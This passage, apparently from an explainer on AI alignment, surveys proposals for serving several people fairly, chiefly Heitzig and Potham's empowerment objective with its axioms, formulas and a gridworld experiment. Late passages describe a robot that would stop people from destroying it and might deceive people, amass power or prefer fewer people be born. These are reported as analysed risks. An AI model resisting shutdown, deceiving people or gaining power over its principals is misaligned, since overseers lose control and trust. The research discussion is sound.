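When people haven't reached an agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms they would hypothetically agree on. This brings back the problem of missing preferences, because working out what a silent group would accept requires knowing something about what it wants. They leave open what makes an agreement fair. It might be fair if everyone gains relative to a fair starting position. It matters a lot that the starting position is fair, because B gained from the earlier bargain too, even though A's better fallback got her the larger share. An agreement might instead be fair if nobody could reasonably reject its terms, which protects B better but requires judging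 what is reasonable.

The proposal is a philosophical argument and a research agenda, with no experimental evidence. It also leaves the boundary problem unsolved, because someone still has to decide who has a stake in each system.

### Protecting people's power to pursue their own goals

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham want an AI system to avoid inferring people's goals. Their robot estimates how many goals each person could achieve, then tries to increase that number, especially for people who can achieve very few. In the shared flat, such a robot wouldn't need data on which temperature anyone prefers. Because only one of the two people can change the temperature, its objective would favor giving the other the code.

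Heitzig and Potham proposed the idea in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). Their revised version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), derives most of the formulas from axioms, which are conditions that any acceptable measure should satisfy.

A goal, in this theory, is any set of states that a person might want the world to be in. For each goal, the robot estimates the probability *C* that the person would reach it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her power, in bits, is

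I = log₂(sum, over all her possible goals, of C²)

Someone who can choose with certainty between two outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power, and someone who can choose between four has 2 bits. Squaring *C* rewards reliability. If a person can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results at 50% each, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and she has no power at all. (The exponent can be any number above 1, but Heitzig and Potham favour 2.)

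Several axioms govern how the robot combines different people's power:

- It doesn't matter who has how much power, only how the amounts are spread.
- More power for anyone, with everyone else's unchanged, is an improvement.
- People whose power stays the same don't affect the comparison between two states.
- Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions.
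- Adding an all-powerful person changes nothing.
- Some losses of power are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up for.

Together with some more technical conditions, these lead to the formula

P = −log₂(sum, over all people, of 2^(−ξI))

where ξ (xi) sets how strongly the robot favours the least powerful. If ξ is 1, a person who can choose with certainty between *k* outcomes adds 1/*k* to the sum, and the robot tries to make the sum small. The table uses invented numbers.

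| | A's options | B's options | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 100 | 2 | 0.510 |
| A gains 100 options | 200 | 2 | 0.505 |
| B gains 1 option | 100 | 3 | 0.343 |
| B loses 1 option and A gains a million | 1,000,100 | 1 | 1.000 |

One more option for B counts for more than any number of extra options for A. The last row shows how the formula protects a person's last real choice, but gains to enough other people can still outweigh its loss. If B drops from two options to one, for example, two other people can outweigh her loss by going from two options to five each. Heitzig and Potham prove that the protection holds against gains to *k* people who also started with two options if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against gains to eight billion such people would require a ξ of about 33, and the robot would then give almost no weight to anyone except the least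 powerful.

In an experiment in the 2025 paper, a locked door in a small gridworld stood between a simulated human and her goal, and the robot didn't know what the goal was. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. This supports the idea that a robot can be useful without guessing what someone wants. But the experiment had only one human, so it couldn't test how the robot would balance one person's power against another's.

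The 2026 paper proves results about simple situations but has no experiments. The robot would limit how many options it offers to avoid overwhelming people. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the robot would ask her to confirm once before obeying. It would usually let people pause it but stop them from destroying it, because they would then permanently lose its help. Heitzig and Potham also expect it to divide money equally between two people if power rises in proportion to money.

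Heitzig and Potham list several problems with their approach. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them achieve more of their goals. It might gain more power than the people it was helping, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand. The axioms don't settle who counts as human or how to treat changes in population. In the formula, each additional person makes the sum larger unless she is all-powerful, so if the robot could influence how many people are born, it might have a reason to prefer fewer. Animals aren't included. They call for independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail.

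Treating all possible goals alike can also favor trivial choices over basic needs. Suppose the robot can give a hungry woman either a reliable meal or a television with a hundred channels. If each channel counts as a separate goal, the television adds far more to her measured power than the meal does, at least until hunger stops her from doing other things. Designers could merge the channels into one goal or give food more weight, but they would then be deciding what matters to her.
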